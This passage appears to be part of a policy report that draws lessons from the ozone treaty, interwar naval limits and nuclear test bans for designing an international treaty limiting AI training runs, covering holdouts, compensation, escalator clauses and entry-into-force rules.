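At a conference in London in 1989, China and India warned that they would not sign the ozone treaty unless developed countries, which they blamed for most of the damage, paid much of their costs. The United States resisted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990), the United States argued as late as May 1990 that the World Bank already had enough money, then reversed in June after pressure from allies, including British prime minister Margaret Thatcher.

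Later that month the members met in London again. They already accounted for more than 90 per cent of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), so the two holdouts mattered mainly because of what they might use later. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that the members agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 and set up a Multilateral Fund for developing countries. Thatcher offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Her offer was also a conditional commitment, but it promised more money rather than more restraint if others joined.

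The fund used the same device. UNEP's *Annex IV* set a three-year budget of $160 million, which could grow by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The clause doesn't mention China or India, but the budget rose to $200 million in June 1991, the month China joined, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The $40 million increase equalled China's own estimate of its costs for the first three years. The budget apparently reached the full $240 million, since UNEP's *Annex VIII* later put unpaid contributions for 1991 to 1993 at $29.5 million, or 12.3 per cent of the total.

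Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying, such as converting factories, buying patents and retraining workers. The recipients also shared control of the fund. If the members could not reach consensus, a decision needed a two-thirds vote that included majorities of both the developing countries the fund served and the other members. The amended treaty also stated that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A developing country that received too little could notify the other members, who then had to meet to consider its case before they could begin non-compliance proceedings against it.

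India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate both promised to recommend it to their governments. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. South Korea joined on 27 February 1992.

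India expected the fund to pay for a phase-out costing about $2 billion, but by June 1995 it had received just over $10 million, according to Sharma's *The phase continues* (1995). India nevertheless remained in the treaty.

### Which of the terms mattered most?

The timing suggests that money was decisive for China and India. The treaty had included trade restrictions since 1987, and the import ban was due to begin by 1990, yet neither country joined until the members had promised to pay. But China's estimate of $40 million over three years came to less than four cents per person. A sum that small could have persuaded China only if switching to other chemicals was cheap, staying out was costly, or the promise to cover future costs was worth much more than the first payments.

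Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers the trade ban the main incentive to join the treaty. He argues that the threat of a ban was credible because members would benefit from carrying it out. Without a ban, production could move to countries outside the treaty, and the members' cuts would achieve less. He writes that the threat alone changed countries' behaviour and that members never had to impose the restrictions.

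The dates of joining are consistent with his view. Excluding successor states such as Croatia, 23 states joined in 1990 and 1991, and 52 in 1992 and 1993, the years just before and after the ban on exports to non-members was due to begin. Israel, which didn't qualify for the payments to developing countries, signed in January 1988 but ratified only in June 1992. But the fund was growing in the same years and manufacturers were developing substitutes, so it isn't possible to tell from the dates whether the ban, the fund or the substitutes led the latecomers to join.

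If the trade ban drove membership, a country should have been more likely to ratify when its main trading partners did. In *Why Cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested statistically whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and found little influence from their largest trading partners. They also rejected free riding as a motive for staying out, and concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did. These findings count against Barrett's explanation but don't refute it, because by 1990 the members produced so much of the world's CFCs that almost any outsider faced the loss of supplies, regardless of which of its own trading partners had joined.

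In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had an effect. Some economists doubted this because they argued that voluntary agreements merely write down what each country would have done alone.

Substitutes for CFCs made every part of the bargain easier. Barrett points out that replacing CFCs cost little compared with the skin cancer deaths it would prevent. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the old one. Cost also mattered to the United States. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2019) contrasts the Senate's unanimous approval of the ozone treaty with American opposition to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which opponents said would seriously harm the economy.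 But in 1990 the substitutes still cost more than CFCs, so poorer countries wanted help.

The parts probably depended on one another. Cheap substitutes kept the bill small enough for the members to pay, and the fund met the two holdouts' stated objection. The approaching export ban then gave them a reason not to hold out for more.

### Applying the terms to AI training

AI chips resemble CFCs in that outsiders need them and few countries can make the best ones. Refusing to sell them to outsiders, as some draft treaties propose, would also be credible for Barrett's reason, since the ban would slow a holdout's training runs even if it failed to persuade the holdout. But CFC makers had a replacement to offer the customers they lost, and chip makers would not. They would have to give up those sales or find other buyers, and would probably lobby against the ban.

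The lack of a substitute is a larger problem for the developers themselves. A refrigerator that runs on another gas still keeps food cold, but nobody sells a safe product that does what the next, larger model would do, partly because nobody knows what that model could do. Developers can improve smaller models, and members could pay for safety research in the hope of making larger runs acceptable sooner, but neither gives a holdout an equivalent product when it joins.

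Compensating a holdout for giving up the chance to lead in AI would also cost far more. The ozone fund's first three-year budget was $240 million, which even after adjusting for inflation is less than two days of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. The fund's members could check the costs they were covering, because factory conversions produce bills, and China's estimate of its costs closely matched UNEP's. Nobody can similarly check what a state or company would lose by giving up its chance to lead in AI, so a holdout could demand almost any price. Members of an AI agreement might do better to offer something specific, such as access to their models or chips for uses below the limit.

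Two-thirds of world consumption was a sensible threshold for the ozone treaty to take effect because every tonne of CFCs adds to the damage. Members with 90 per cent of consumption could prevent most of the harm while they waited for the rest to join. With AI, the danger may come from one very capable model. If members held 90 per cent of the world's computing power, an outsider with the other 10 per cent might still have enough for a run above the limit. A treaty with a threshold based on shares could therefore take effect without the developer that mattered most, a risk that a rule naming the states required to join avoids.

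AI development also moves faster than the ozone treaty did. India joined four years and nine months after the first countries signed the Montreal Protocol. If the largest AI training runs grew fourfold each year, as in the earlier example of a leader and a follower, they would be more than 700 times larger after that time. A ten-year exemption for developers that are behind would make the limit meaningless.

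AI companies' offers so far resemble those made in the climate negotiations more than the terms of the ozone treaty. Barrett recounts that European governments repeatedly offered to do more if other rich countries did the same. In 1992 they proposed a carbon and energy tax on that condition, and dropped it when the others refused. Before the Kyoto conference they offered a 15 per cent cut in emissions on the same condition, and eventually settled for 8 per cent. The other countries lost no trade by refusing in either case.

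Kyoto also shows how one holdout can give countries that are still deciding more bargaining power. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests and land as a condition of ratifying. The other members kept them in the treaty by accepting smaller cuts. If a leading AI state refused a training limit, other states with strong developers could make similar demands, and each exemption would leave more room for large training runs.

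## Warship limits, 1922 to 1938

Battleships resemble large AI training runs more closely than CFCs do. Only a few rival states could build them, each one took years and a great deal of money, and a half-built one was hard to hide. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit them. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, then gave notice in 1934 that it was ending the treaty. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without Japan in 1936. Its escalator clauses let them loosen their own limits if a country outside the treaty refused or exceeded those limits.

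### The price of Japan's consent

The five countries signed the first treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. Its text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924), sets separate limits on each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
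|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre, and with some exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The United States gave up 13 capital ships it was still building, and Japan gave up six.

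Japan accepted a ceiling of 60 per cent of the American one in return for a freeze on bases in much of the western Pacific. The United States could not build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, or expand its repair facilities there. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Taiwan and several island groups. Hawaii was exempt.

Bases could substitute for ships because a fleet far from home loses strength without fuel and repairs nearby. To illustrate with invented percentages, if the American fleet lost 40 per cent of its strength by crossing the Pacific, its 525,000 tons would be equivalent to 315,000, exactly Japan's total. If new bases cut the loss to 30 per cent, Japan would need 367,500 tons to match the American fleet. On these figures, the freeze on bases was worth 52,500 tons to Japan, or one and a half of the largest battleships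 that the treaty allowed. The United States probably gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, since Congress was unlikely to pay for the bases anyway.

Japan also kept the Mutsu, a new battleship of 33,800 tons. In return, the other two leading navies could each add two modern battleships. The United States could finish two that were under construction if it scrapped two old ones, and Britain could build two new ones if it scrapped four.

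The treaty let each country modernise the ships it kept, within limits. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to a ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, for example by thickening the decks or adding bulges along the hull to absorb a torpedo's explosion. It could not strengthen the side armour or change the number or calibre of the main guns, although France and Italy had more freedom. Members could therefore keep old ships useful against new dangers without making them much more threatening to other battleships. An AI agreement could similarly let developers retrain an existing model to resist misuse, but inspectors would find it harder to distinguish this from training for greater capability than to distinguish new deck armour from new guns.

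### Competition in other ships

The 1922 treaty set no overall limits on cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies soon built cruisers up to that maximum. Japan could not match Britain's battleships under the treaty, but it could build as many cruisers as it could afford. France also wanted to keep this freedom, and when it ratified the treaty in August 1923, it declared that the ratios for capital ships and carriers could not extend to other types.

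The members took eight years to close most of this gap. A second treaty, signed in London in April 1930, limited the remaining categories of American, British and Japanese warships, according to the text in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that the five countries also agreed not to start replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. But each new category brought another argument about ratios. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a Japanese newspaper's report that Admiral Kanji Kato, the chief of the naval staff, objected to 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Japan's naval staff regarded 70 per cent as the minimum.

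The treaty did limit aircraft carriers, but navies had so few that they could still build many more. It even let each country convert into carriers two of the capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan converted the Akagi, which was on its scrap list, and used it in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. By then carriers were replacing battleships as the most important warships, so the treaty had helped to shift effort to the newer weapon.

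### Japan asks for a level cap

Any member could end the 1922 treaty for all members at the end of 1936 by giving at least two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after the others refused to do so jointly. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratios and the most aggressive types of warship. *Japan to Act*, on Papers Past, reports that Japan would discard half its navy in exchange for a common maximum.

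Japan was asking for the same limit as Britain and the United States. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation to the next conference, described this as a change from 5-5-3 to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. Applied to the battleship ceilings, 3-3-3 would have lowered the British and American limits by 210,000 tons each, while 5-5-5 would have let Japan build another 210,000 tons, two-thirds of its existing allowance.

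The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935 (Office of the Historian, *London Naval Conference, 1935*). On 15 January 1936, Davis, the chairman of the American delegation, rejected Japan's plan for equal fleets (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). He argued that equal fleets would not give equal security because countries differed in their distance from rivals, their coastlines and the territory they had to defend, so Japan would have more than it needed for defence. He offered to cut every fleet by the same proportion, which would have preserved the ratio. Japan left the conference.

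Distance alone doesn't support Davis's argument. If the two fleets were equal and each lost strength by crossing the Pacific, each would still be stronger in its own waters. He also needed his point that the United States and Britain had more to defend. The United States had coasts on two oceans and Britain had an empire, while Japan could keep its fleet together.

Historians disagree about whether the ratio drove Japan out of the naval treaty. Saito gave it as the reason, and Japanese naval officers had resented it for years. But Japan had lived with the ratio for more than a decade, and by 1934 it had seized Manchuria. According to an American telegram from that December, published by the Office of the Historian, withdrawing from the naval treaty was legal, and Japan's illegal act was violating the Nine Power Treaty, a 1922 agreement to respect China's independence and territory. A government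 intent on expanding in China had reason to want a larger fleet whatever ratio its rivals offered.

Japan's refusal to join the 1936 treaty, which dropped the ratios, is inconclusive evidence of how much the ratios mattered. Japan had asked for an equal ceiling, but the treaty limited only the size of each ship, not the number, so the United States could build more ships than Japan could afford. Davis (1936) told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that France and Italy also refused to continue the ratios. France still signed the new treaty, and Italy joined later. Resentment of the ratio was real, but a better ratio alone would probably not have kept Japan in.

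### How the escalator clauses worked

Britain, France and the United States signed the new treaty on 25 March 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships but lowered the limit on their guns from 16 inches to 14, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Each member had to announce its building programme every year and give the details of each ship at least four months before starting it.

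One escalator clause was automatic. If any of the five countries that signed in 1922 had not accepted 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would return to 16 inches. The other clause, Article 25, applied if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, and it required several steps:

1. A member that wanted to exceed the limits told the others exactly how far it meant to go and why.
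2. The members consulted, with the aim of keeping any departure as small as possible.
3. Three months after the first notice, each member could exceed the limits, subject to anything they had agreed in the meantime.

The Navy General Board, a naval history site, notes that people often confuse the two clauses and think the automatic one also raised the tonnage limit. The members negotiated that increase a year later.

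| Date | Event | Members' battleship limits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 1936 | Three countries sign the treaty | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns |
| 27 March 1937 | Japan rejects 14-inch guns | Unchanged |
| 1 April 1937 | The deadline passes | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns |
| 12 February 1938 | Japan refuses to disclose its building plans | Unchanged |
| By 1 April 1938 | Britain and the United States invoke Article 25 | Unchanged for three months |
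| 30 June 1938 | The three members agree on a new limit | 45,000 tons, 16-inch guns |

Britain made a last appeal to Japan before the first deadline. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, reported in January 1937 that Britain would ask whether Japan meant to be the only country opposing a 14-inch limit on guns (Hull, 1937, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan first answered that it would not accept limits on the type of ship without limits on the number (Hull, 1937, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*). Britain's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament in April of Japan's final refusal (Hansard, 1937).

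The automatic clause let Japan raise everyone's gun limit by refusing the lower one, even if Japan never built a larger gun. Members did not have to use the higher limit, and Britain kept its existing designs. The late deadline also made planning difficult. In June 1937, according to the Office of the Historian, the United States still had to choose the guns for two battleships it had begun to build.

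### An outsider that would not answer

By early 1938, according to Time, Britain, France and the United States had heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships. On 5 February they asked Japan for assurances, and a week later it refused. A Japanese naval spokesman said, in a report in Papers Past, that supplying the information would in effect bind Japan to limits it had rejected, but that other countries would use its silence as an excuse to build.

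On 8 March, Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had exceeded the limits. He still thought Japan's refusal to answer affected American security. Britain stated in its formal notice, quoted in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, that without a Japanese denial it had to treat the reports as substantially correct.

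Japan's ambassador in London had asked which assurances would prevent escalation, according to a telegram of 1 March published by the Office of the Historian. British officials replied that Japan would have to declare that it was not building ships outside the limits and did not currently intend to. Japan could not honestly have said this, because it had already begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

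Shipyard inspectors could have established how large Japan's new ships were, but none of the naval treaties provided for them. Members reported the size of their own ships and trusted one another's figures, while countries outside the treaties did not have to report anything. The members therefore correctly suspected Japan of building ships above the existing limit but greatly underestimated their size, and the new limit they chose in response was well below what Japan was building.

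The United States, Britain and France nearly chose to have no limit at all. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, sent in March, Hull ruled out any new ceiling for the rest of the treaty's life. The British and French objected. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that at talks on 12 April, British officials argued that even a high limit was better than none. The French feared that without one, European navies would start building larger ships of other types too. In May, Hull accepted 45,000 tons as the lowest limit the United States could agree to, and soon afterwards he told the British to choose between that and no limit.

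### What the clauses achieved

The escalator clauses let willing countries sign without being stuck with weaker ships than a country that hadn't signed. They also kept some restraint in place after the limits rose. Britain announced that it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being, and it signed a similar protocol with Germany on the same day, according to Hansard (1938). France would stay at 35,000 tons if no European country except Britain went higher, as Papers Past's *New Battleships* reported. Italy joined the new limit on 2 December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). War began nine months later, so we can't know how long this restraint would have lasted.

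The clauses did not bring Japan back. Under them it faced the threat of larger foreign battleships, but Japan already expected a naval race and preferred one to the terms on offer. It had already accepted a worse prospect when it left. In January 1936 the naval journalist Hector Bywater predicted that Japan's withdrawal would lead the United States to build the world's greatest navy by 1942 and perhaps new Pacific bases, according to Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*.

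The members also had nothing like the ozone treaty's trade ban. They agreed not to build oversized warships for outsiders, but Japan had its own shipyards. A ban on selling AI chips would have the same weakness against a holdout that could make enough of its own.

### Release steps for a training limit

Members of an AI agreement could copy the naval clauses by setting a common limit, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and stating in advance that it would rise to 2 × 10²⁶ if an outsider exceeded it. Members would then still share a limit, whereas the release clauses in AI companies' own safety policies let each company decide how far to relax its commitments. The limit should rise only in response to a training run. If it rose whenever a named developer refused to sign, that developer would have the same veto that Japan had over the 14-inch gun limit.

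The naval timetable would be too slow for training runs. The 1922 treaty's replacement schedule allowed three years to build a battleship, so a three-month wait was a twelfth of the building time. An outsider could finish a training run in three months. Members would have to respond within weeks, which leaves little time to negotiate a new limit, so they have good reason to agree on the steps beforehand.

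Members would also need a rule for an outsider that refuses to answer. If they treated silence as proof, they might act on a false rumour, but if they waited for proof, a secret project could get far ahead. Modern inspection methods could reduce both risks, but an outsider has no duty to admit inspectors. Members could instead require an independent sign of a large run, such as unusual chip purchases or electricity use, before counting an outsider's silence against it.

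Developers would put more effort into work that a FLOP threshold doesn't count, such as running finished models for longer, just as navies turned to cruisers. The 1922 treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical changes. An AI agreement would need to review what it counts far more often, because its members could shift computing power to an unrestricted use much faster than a navy could build a new kind of ship.

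## The nuclear test bans

The 1922 naval treaty left cruisers unrestricted, and navies built as many as they could afford. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests also left a gap by allowing underground explosions, but that gap helped get the treaty ratified, because the American military would not support a ban that stopped it from improving its weapons. A second treaty, adopted in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion. It has 179 ratifications but still isn't in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and nine of them have not.

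### What the American military asked for

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban in 1958. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two did the same, and the resulting pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The talks failed over inspection. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismometer, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the United States reduced its demand from 20 visits a year to eight or ten, and that President Kennedy would consider five, while the Soviet leader Khrushchev offered two or three at most. Without inspections, each side could detect tests in the air, under water or in space much more reliably than underground tests, so in July 1963 the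 three countries agreed to ban all but underground tests.

The treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would have doomed it. In April they had argued that only tests in every environment could keep American weapons superior. By August they had changed their position, for reasons given in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They still saw disadvantages. The United States could not overtake the Soviet lead in very large bombs, while the Soviet Union could use underground tests to catch up in small ones. But the treaty might slow the spread of nuclear weapons and divide the Soviet Union from China, and they thought four safeguards would make the risks acceptable:

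1. The United States would run an aggressive, continuing programme of underground tests to improve its weapons.
2. It would maintain modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
3. It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it.
4. It would get better at detecting violations and at following Soviet and Chinese progress.

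Kennedy promised all this in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders on 10 September, and the Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 to 19. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes the letter as instrumental in winning the support of the Republican leader and, through him, the Senate. No foreign government had to agree to the safeguards. Kennedy got his own military's consent by promising it work that the treaty permitted.

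The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 347 American tests up to the end of 1963 and 683 afterwards, and 221 and then 494 Soviet tests. A Pentagon official said in 1971 that without the underground tests, two new American missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept checking that the government honoured its promises. In their fifteenth report, in 1977, they rated support for underground testing and the laboratories only marginally adequate, according to a Department of Defense history. Readiness to resume atmospheric tests mattered less as underground tests improved, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it.

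### France and China stay out

France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty. Kennedy had hoped it would put pressure on China's weapons programme or at least isolate the country. China's leaders saw the treaty as directed against them and exploded their first bomb 14 months after the others signed. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, according to the National Security Archive (2013). France held 50 atmospheric tests in all, including those before the treaty, and China held 23.

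The treaty had no measure against holdouts comparable to the ozone treaty's trade ban. The Pentagon even took advantage of the French tests by secretly collecting data on the effects of nuclear weapons, although State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part. Members of an agreement to limit training runs might be similarly tempted to copy methods from a holdout's larger model while keeping their own runs small.

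The treaty survived without France and China because they were too far behind to threaten either superpower's position. A holdout with capabilities closer to the superpowers' would have been harder to ignore. Because the treaty allowed underground tests, France and China could also stop polluting the air without giving up their weapons programmes, and they eventually moved all their testing underground.

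### Forty-four required ratifications

The 1996 treaty takes effect 180 days after all the states listed in its second annex have ratified it. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the annex lists the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, formally took part in that body's 1996 session, and had a nuclear power or research reactor. The list therefore includes Bangladesh and Peru as well as every state known to have nuclear weapons.

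The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The table adds the Arms Control Association's figures for their nuclear tests.

| State | Position on the treaty | Reported tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | 1,030 | 1992 |
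| Russia | Ratified in 2000, revoked its ratification in 2023 | 715, including Soviet tests | 1990 |
| China | Signed, not ratified | 45 | 1996 |
| India | Not signed | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | Not signed | 2 | 1998 |
| North Korea | Not signed | 6 | 2017 |
| Egypt, Iran and Israel | Signed, not ratified | None | |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is no closer to taking effect than it was in 2009. It still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, the same number the Congressional Research Service listed that year. Indonesia has since ratified, but Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

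A long list of required states makes failure likely even when almost all of them are willing. If each of 44 states had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only 41 per cent. With five states it would be 90 per cent. The rule also makes refusal easy, since each of the nine holdouts can cite the other eight as a reason not to ratify, and no state gains a binding promise from its rivals by ratifying alone. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation set up to run the treaty, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). None of the three would then have to go first, but six other states would still have to ratify.

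Naming the states that must ratify still suits a training limit better than the ozone treaty's threshold based on shares of consumption, but the list should be short. The United States and China might be enough, whereas listing every country with a large data centre would give a veto to governments with no frontier developer. The members could also agree that if a named state has not ratified after a year, those that have may bring the treaty into force without it. The 1996 treaty lets its ratifiers meet after three years to speed up ratification, but it does not let them waive the requirement that every named state ratify.

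### India's objections and Pakistan's condition

India had called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954 and joined the 1963 treaty in the hope that disarmament would follow, but underground testing grew instead. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996) reports the explanation that India's ambassador to the UN, Prakash Shah, gave for not signing the new treaty. India wanted the preamble to commit the parties to eliminating nuclear weapons within a fixed period, though it had not insisted on a date. The nuclear powers would not discuss such a commitment.

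Shah also complained that the treaty let those powers go on improving their weapons. India had asked negotiators to drop the word "explosion", so that the ban would also cover laboratory tests and computer simulation, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. India therefore refused partly because the treaty still allowed the nuclear powers to do this work.

His third objection was to the list of 44. He said negotiators had changed the entry-into-force rule to put pressure on India after it announced that it would not sign. India proposed using the rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required ratification by any 65 states, so that the other countries could go ahead without India. They rejected this, and Shah said they had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto". India then blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia took it to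 the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September. Inter Press Service reported that India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, called the adoption a hollow achievement because India could still keep the treaty from taking effect.

The American negotiator said that India's real reason was to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 support his claim. The nuclear powers could have checked whether India was sincere by accepting the sentence it proposed for the preamble, but they would have had to promise something they had no intention of doing.

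Pakistan made its signature depend on India's. It tested its first bomb in 1998, 15 days after India's last test. The condition is reasonable, since Pakistan would not want to be bound while its main rival was free to test. But both countries are among the 44 that must ratify the treaty, so India's refusal keeps two of them out.

### Laboratories in place of tests

The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since September 1992. In 1993 Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the skills needed to maintain nuclear weapons, and in 1995 President Clinton made his support for a complete ban conditional on six safeguards, including this program. The weapons laboratories got the world's largest laser, a machine that takes detailed X-rays of imploding bomb cores made without plutonium, and a series of the world's most powerful computers. The Observer Research Foundation's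 *CTBT remains an elusive goal* explains that scientists use this equipment to simulate how a weapon behaves and check the results against data from earlier tests.

Congress provided $68.9 billion for maintaining warheads from fiscal year 1996 through 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. This was the whole maintenance budget, so the government would have spent much of it even if testing had continued. By 2009 the secretaries of energy and defence had concluded in 13 yearly assessments that the weapons were safe and reliable without testing.

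The Joint Chiefs supported the 1996 treaty with these safeguards, as their predecessors had supported the 1963 treaty. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Approval required two-thirds in favour. Opponents argued that other countries could test in secret and that only a test could prove that a weapon worked. They did not object to the safeguards. Jesse Helms, who helped lead the opposition, said so, and the Senate unanimously added the safeguards to the resolution before rejecting it.

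The laboratories' funding didn't depend on the vote, so a senator who wanted modern laboratories could have them without the treaty. The 1996 ban also required more of the military than the 1963 one, which had let weapons designers keep testing. Under the 1996 ban, simulation had to replace testing altogether, and in 1999 it had only a few years' record. The treaty's defeat suggests that research funding works best as an incentive when a holdout can get it only by joining and already believes that the research can replace what it gives up.

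### Monitoring before the treaty is in force

The treaty's monitoring stations already operate around the world. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that they can detect explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. American officials accuse China of conducting a smaller test on 22 June 2020, muffled by a large underground cavity. They cite a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan. China denies the accusation, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the United States imitated a muffled test with conventional explosives in a tunnel to get better at detecting such tests.

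A visit might settle such a dispute, but members can demand on-site inspections only once the treaty is in force. Money is also a problem. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports that some countries are behind on their payments while the budget stays flat. Even so, the network has given governments decades of practice that they would have missed if they had waited for India or the Senate. States could similarly begin reporting their AI chips and large training runs before any limit binds them.

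Countries have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. That restraint is now at risk. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the resumption of testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first. In March 2026 a senior American official said the government had not decided what form a testing programme would take, but called not testing an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) warned that if the United States tested, other countries would follow and use their tests to catch up with American knowledge. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

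### Did the concessions defeat the purpose?

Burr and Montford argue that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine. The treaty may also have delayed a complete ban. Fear of radioactive fallout had driven the public campaign against testing, and once the superpowers moved their tests underground, no government seriously attempted a complete ban until President Carter's did in the late 1970s.

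The usual reply is that there would otherwise have been no treaty. This is convincing for 1963, when the two sides could not agree on inspections for a complete ban and the Joint Chiefs could have blocked even the partial one. The treaty also ended atmospheric tests by its three members, which the public wanted most. But it did little to limit weapons development.

The concessions of the 1990s did less damage, because they mainly preserved existing weapons. When engineers extended the life of the W76, the most numerous American warhead, they kept its nuclear parts as close as possible to the originals, since small differences could greatly affect its performance. They would have had less reason for caution if they could have tested a new design. India was right that laboratories could continue weapons research under the ban, but simulation did not give designers the freedom that testing had.

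### Research that a training limit could leave open

The four safeguards of 1963 suggest what AI developers or their governments might ask for in return for accepting a training limit.

| Safeguard in 1963 | Possible counterpart in AI | Risk to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | Experiments and training runs below the limit | Better methods make each permitted run more capable |
| Modern laboratories | Funded computing for research on safety and security | Some of the research also increases capability |
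| Readiness to resume | Keeping chips, staff and plans for larger runs | A member can break out quickly |
| Better detection | Funding for inspection methods | Small |

Smaller experiments pose the greatest risk to a limit on training runs. Suppose the limit bans single runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer's chips can perform 10²⁷ FLOP a year. The developer could carry out a thousand experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each in that year. If these produced a method that needed a third of the computation for the same result, a permitted run of 10²⁶ FLOP would match one of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar weakness, because it capped each underground test at 150 kilotons but set no figure for the number of tests. An AI agreement could give each developer a yearly computing allowance for all its experiments combined, and some draft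 treaties would restrict the research itself.

Stockpile stewardship is a better model than underground testing. Members could pay for work that makes existing models safer and more dependable, such as testing them for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights from theft and studying how they reach their answers. Researchers would keep their jobs and their access to large computers, which should make the limit easier for laboratories to accept. But a company that expects its next model to be far more valuable than its current one would still give up much more than the weapons laboratories did, because those laboratories already had working warheads.

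## Draft treaties that limit AI training

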